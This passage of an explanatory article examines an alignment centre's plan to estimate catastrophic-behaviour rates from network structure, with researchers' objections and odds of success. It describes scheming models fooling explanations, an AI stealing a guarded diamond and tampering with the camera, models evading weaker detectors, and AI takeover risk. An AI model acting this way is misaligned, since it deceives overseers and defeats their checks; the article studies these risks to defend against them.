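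Their conjecture concerns random tanh networks with n inputs, n outputs and a depth proportional to log n. The surprising property is that none of the 2^n inputs made up of +1s and −1s gives an all-negative output. The conjecture is otherwise the same as the original.

However, the sizes seem to need adjusting. If the outputs are independent, each input has a 2^−n chance of making them all negative, so the expected number of such inputs is one, and about 37% of random networks have the property. V cannot accept all of these and still reject 99% of random networks. Requiring only half of the outputs to be negative would fix this, because the expected number of such inputs would rise to 2^(n/2) and the chance of having none would fall to e^(−2^(n/2)).

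### What an answer would show

Dunbar and Aaronson take no position on whether their conjecture is true. They think a proof of the original conjecture would be evidence that rare behaviours leave detectable structure. A refutation would be evidence that inscrutable circuits can be common, and we should then expect to find some inside AI models.

Either result would fall well short of what the centre's plan requires. The conjecture only requires that good advice exists, and finding it could take longer than training the model. The advice also doesn't have to describe structure in any natural sense, as long as V accepts it. Finally, V outputs only yes or no, but a safety case needs a rate.

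The conjecture covers every circuit with the property, so a few contrived circuits could also refute it, even though training might never produce anything like them. Neyman accepts that the conjecture could be false for reasons unrelated to explanation, but thinks it is more likely to be true for an unsatisfying reason. If it turns out to be false in a meaningful way, the centre might lose faith that neural networks are explainable and change direction.

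The conjecture may never be proved. Neyman suspects that, if true, it is independent of the standard axioms of mathematics, because nobody could rule out that some circuit has the property by pure chance. The Alignment Project still lists proving it among the problems it would like to fund. Finding a specific V that appears to work seems more realistic and would be more useful.

Matolcsi finds the principle doubtful even within mathematics. The centre's researchers went through many famous theorems and conjectures and nearly always found a short heuristic argument. An exception was the Hadamard conjecture, which says that for every multiple of 4, there is a square grid of that size, filled with +1s and −1s, in which any two rows agree in exactly half of their places. Mathematicians overwhelmingly believe the conjecture, but the centre's researchers could not find a simple reason for it to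 be true. Under their principle, they must therefore believe that it is false or that everyone has missed the reason. Matolcsi calls this an awkward belief on which to base a plan for aligning AI.

### Facts that have no explanation inside the network

Matolcsi worries most about facts that a model has simply learned from data. If you type "Barack" into GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, it continues with "Obama". The full explanation involves an election and the history that led up to it, none of which is in the network. The only explanation within the network is that "Obama" usually follows "Barack" in the training data.

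An estimator therefore has to accept some regularities as given, but not too many. If it also accepted as a brute fact that the model behaves well whenever someone asks it to, the explanation would be useless, because a deceptive model would fit it equally well. The line has to fall somewhere between these two cases, and Matolcsi knows of no good proposal for drawing it.

Searching for deeper explanations everywhere doesn't work either. Suppose a model has learned that apples fall and that the Moon goes round the Earth, but hasn't learned any connection between the two. A search that rewards deeper explanations might use up its resources rediscovering Newton's theory of gravity, which has no effect on what the model does, and never reach the part of the network that matters for safety. The centre answers that an explanation needs to cover only as much as the model has learned. Matolcsi says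 he never understood how to make this precise.

Models that use tools add another complication. Explaining why a model succeeds at a task with a search engine requires assumptions about what is on the internet. People make such assumptions constantly. For example, we expect to find food in the shops because the staff are competent and their job is to stock it. But suppose an AI system guards a diamond, and we explain the diamond's presence on camera by saying that a competent system wants it to appear there. That explanation works just as well if the system has stolen the diamond and tampered with the camera.

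One defender of the plan replied that ordinary training already solves the same problem. A language model learns which facts to memorise and which to derive from a general rule through training that reduces its prediction error, without anyone specifying which is which. A search for explanations might do the same with a suitable score. Matolcsi answered that training only has to find whatever improves performance, whereas a search for explanations must also reliably uncover scheming, even when this doesn't help explain the model's performance. He sees no reason why a general score would favour doing so.

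A member of the centre's staff first suggested postponing the issue until heuristic explanations worked for purely mathematical tasks, such as those in AlgZoo. After further discussion, they conceded that any realistic application to alignment would have to deal with learned facts, and that both problems were worth working on in parallel. Paul Christiano, who returned to the centre as executive director in 2026, now counts separating learned facts from computation among its most ambitious goals, so the problem remains open.

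### Whether logic and statistics belong together

Dmitry Vaintrob, a mathematician who spent about three months at the centre, originally had a more basic objection. The centre wanted a single formal language for both proofs and statistical estimates. Vaintrob thought the two merely happen to appear together in examples such as the twin primes. Simple random models often work well in number theory, but he considered this no deeper than the fact that π is often the right answer in a trigonometry exam. Scientists can study DNA both as a chemical and as a store of information, but that doesn't mean there is a grand theory combining chemistry with information theory.

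He partly changed his mind in early 2025, after a conversation with Scott Aaronson about the no-coincidence principle. A circuit might always output 0 for logical or statistical reasons. For example, one circuit might test cases of the Riemann hypothesis and output 1 only if it finds a counterexample. Explaining why it always outputs 0 requires knowing that the hypothesis is true. Another circuit might output 1 only when a scrambled string of 100 bits is all zeros. The explanation is then statistical, because each input has only a 2^−100 chance of producing a 1. A large circuit can contain parts of both kinds, so a language for explaining circuits needs both logical and statistical arguments.

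Vaintrob still thinks that logic would limit a fully general theory, because some true statements have no proof, and he thinks the twin primes are a misleading example for promoting the project. He would prefer detailed results about particular systems. The centre's later work on random networks is closer to what he prefers, but it contains little logic, so it hasn't really tested whether the two kinds of argument combine well.

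### Choosing which arguments to give

Heuristic estimates also depend on who supplies the arguments. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* illustrates this with a sum that adds the sixth digit after the decimal point of the square root of each number from 101 to 120. Before any roots are calculated, the best estimate for each digit is 4.5, the average of 0 to 9, so the estimate of the sum is 90. The sixth digit for 101 is 5, and an estimator given this digit raises its estimate to 90.5.

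The true sum is 78. Suppose someone calculates all twenty digits but reveals only the eleven below 4.5. These add up to 18, and the estimator still assumes 4.5 for each of the other nine, so its estimate falls to 58.5. Revealing only the nine high digits would instead raise the estimate to 109.5, even though every argument in both cases is a correct calculation.

Letting critics add their own arguments would help, since an estimator given all twenty digits gets the right answer whoever supplied them. It would help less if only the company that built the model had access to its weights. In the centre's plan, an automated search chooses the explanation and is scored on how well that explanation accounts for the model's behaviour. Making the risk look small therefore doesn't directly improve the score, although the search may still miss things.

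An estimator that is hard to mislead would be better. In 2024 the centre tried to define one, starting from the idea that a good estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. If it can predict that its estimate is probably too low, that estimate should already be higher.

The first attempt at a definition was a rule called iterated estimation. Write G(Y | Π) for the estimate of Y given a set of arguments Π, and let Π′ be a smaller set contained in Π. The rule is

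G(G(Y | Π) | Π′) = G(Y | Π′).

Under the rule, after learning the digit for 101, the estimator should expect its estimate to still be 90.5 after it also learns the digit for 102. But an estimator could follow the rule by recognising questions about its own estimates and giving the required answer. The rule also doesn't constrain its answers to ordinary questions.

The second attempt, called accuracy, measured errors from outside. It asks that over some range of quantities Y, the estimator's errors be uncorrelated with a chosen predictor X:

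E[(Y − G(Y | Π)) · X] = 0.

If this condition fails, adding some multiple of X to the estimates would improve them. Linear regression is the standard way to satisfy the condition for several predictors at once, because it finds the best weight for each. But the paper shows that even for a simple problem about products of normally distributed quantities, a fast general method of finding the exact weights would also solve 3-SAT, which nobody knows how to do in polynomial time.

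A second problem concerned the permanent of a grid, the sum of all products that take one entry from each row and column. There are simple estimates based on the row totals, the column totals and the total of the whole grid. For a 2-by-2 grid with random normal entries, regression combines them as

0.8 × (row estimate + column estimate) − 0.4 × (whole-grid estimate).

For a grid with a single 1 and three 0s, this method combines row and column estimates of 0 with a whole-grid estimate of 1/8 to give −0.05, but a grid without negative entries cannot have a negative permanent. Multiplying the row and column estimates and dividing by the whole-grid estimate gives the correct answer, 0, and never gives a negative answer for such grids. But that more sensible method fails the accuracy condition for every natural range of grids. The researchers therefore rejected accuracy as a definition and left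 the question open. Nobody can yet certify that an estimator combines arguments fairly, so a reviewer would have to judge each estimate individually.

### Training against the estimate

The last step of the plan creates a further problem, because it trains the model on the same estimate that is used as evidence of its safety. Suppose developers have 1,000 versions of a model, all with a true catastrophe rate of one in a billion. The estimator is typically wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, and its errors for different versions are independent. If the developers pick the version with the lowest estimate, that estimate will be about 1,700 times too low. They will believe that the rate is below one in a trillion, although they haven't improved it. Training involves many more choices than this, and each one can exploit the estimator's errors.

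Winer answers that the estimator has to be robust against such pressure. Mechanistic estimates have an advantage because they never rely on the assumption that a component behaves well. He wants to break the network into pieces that are each too simple to deceive anyone and cannot coordinate with one another. The program that monitors training would also keep updating the advice to cover any new structure that arises in response to the estimate.

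This is more a requirement than a solution. Under the matching sampling principle, estimates are accurate on average over networks, but training against an estimate selects for networks on which the estimate is wrong. The only direct evidence is the small test by Wu and colleagues, in which training on an estimate worked slightly worse than ordinary training.

The detector can also make errors. Neyman and colleagues note that a model smarter than the detector might find catastrophic outputs that look harmless to the detector. One proposal is to use a weaker but trusted model as the detector and let it think for a very long time about each output. Matolcsi asks how anyone would know that the weaker model was still trustworthy after thinking for so long. Behaviour can in principle also be hidden behind cryptographic structure, where no efficient analysis of the network would find it.

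### The odds

Christiano says the plan rests on two assumptions. He considers the first, that all computational behaviour has a good explanation in principle, very likely. He gives less than even odds to the second, that finding the explanation of a network is not much harder than training it. He gives the centre about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its researchers' work obsolete.

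Christiano thinks this is worth pursuing because other approaches could fail together, and a plan that works differently might still succeed. For example, much current research tries to influence how models generalise from their training, and all of it could fail if highly capable models end up pursuing reward no matter how people train them. He estimates a 20–30% chance that existing methods of aligning and controlling AI will fail before AI is broadly superhuman. Counting smaller benefits too, he expects the centre's work over the next few years to lower the risk of an AI takeover by about a fiftieth, say from 20% to 19.6%.

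Matolcsi thinks the project has roughly zero chance of success. He compares it to building a bridge across the Atlantic, with one team laying bricks in Liverpool while another plans the road in New York. He expects that it may still produce useful techniques.

Other interpretability researchers have become less ambitious. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced that the company's interpretability team had moved from trying to reverse-engineer models completely to working on practical safety problems where it can measure progress. Neel Nanda, who leads the team, told Wiblin in July 2025 that recognising 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time should be enough to help people muddle through. *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds* quotes him as seeing no realistic prospect of understanding models well enough to give the robust guarantees some people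 want.

That experience counts only partly against the centre's plan, because Nanda's team wanted explanations that people could understand, which the centre doesn't require. But the messiness that kept the team from reaching its goal may also make the centre's goal harder to reach. Christiano regards the centre's plan as a specific bet that can fail visibly, and he thinks that if it fails, there is a good chance of finding out within six to twelve months.
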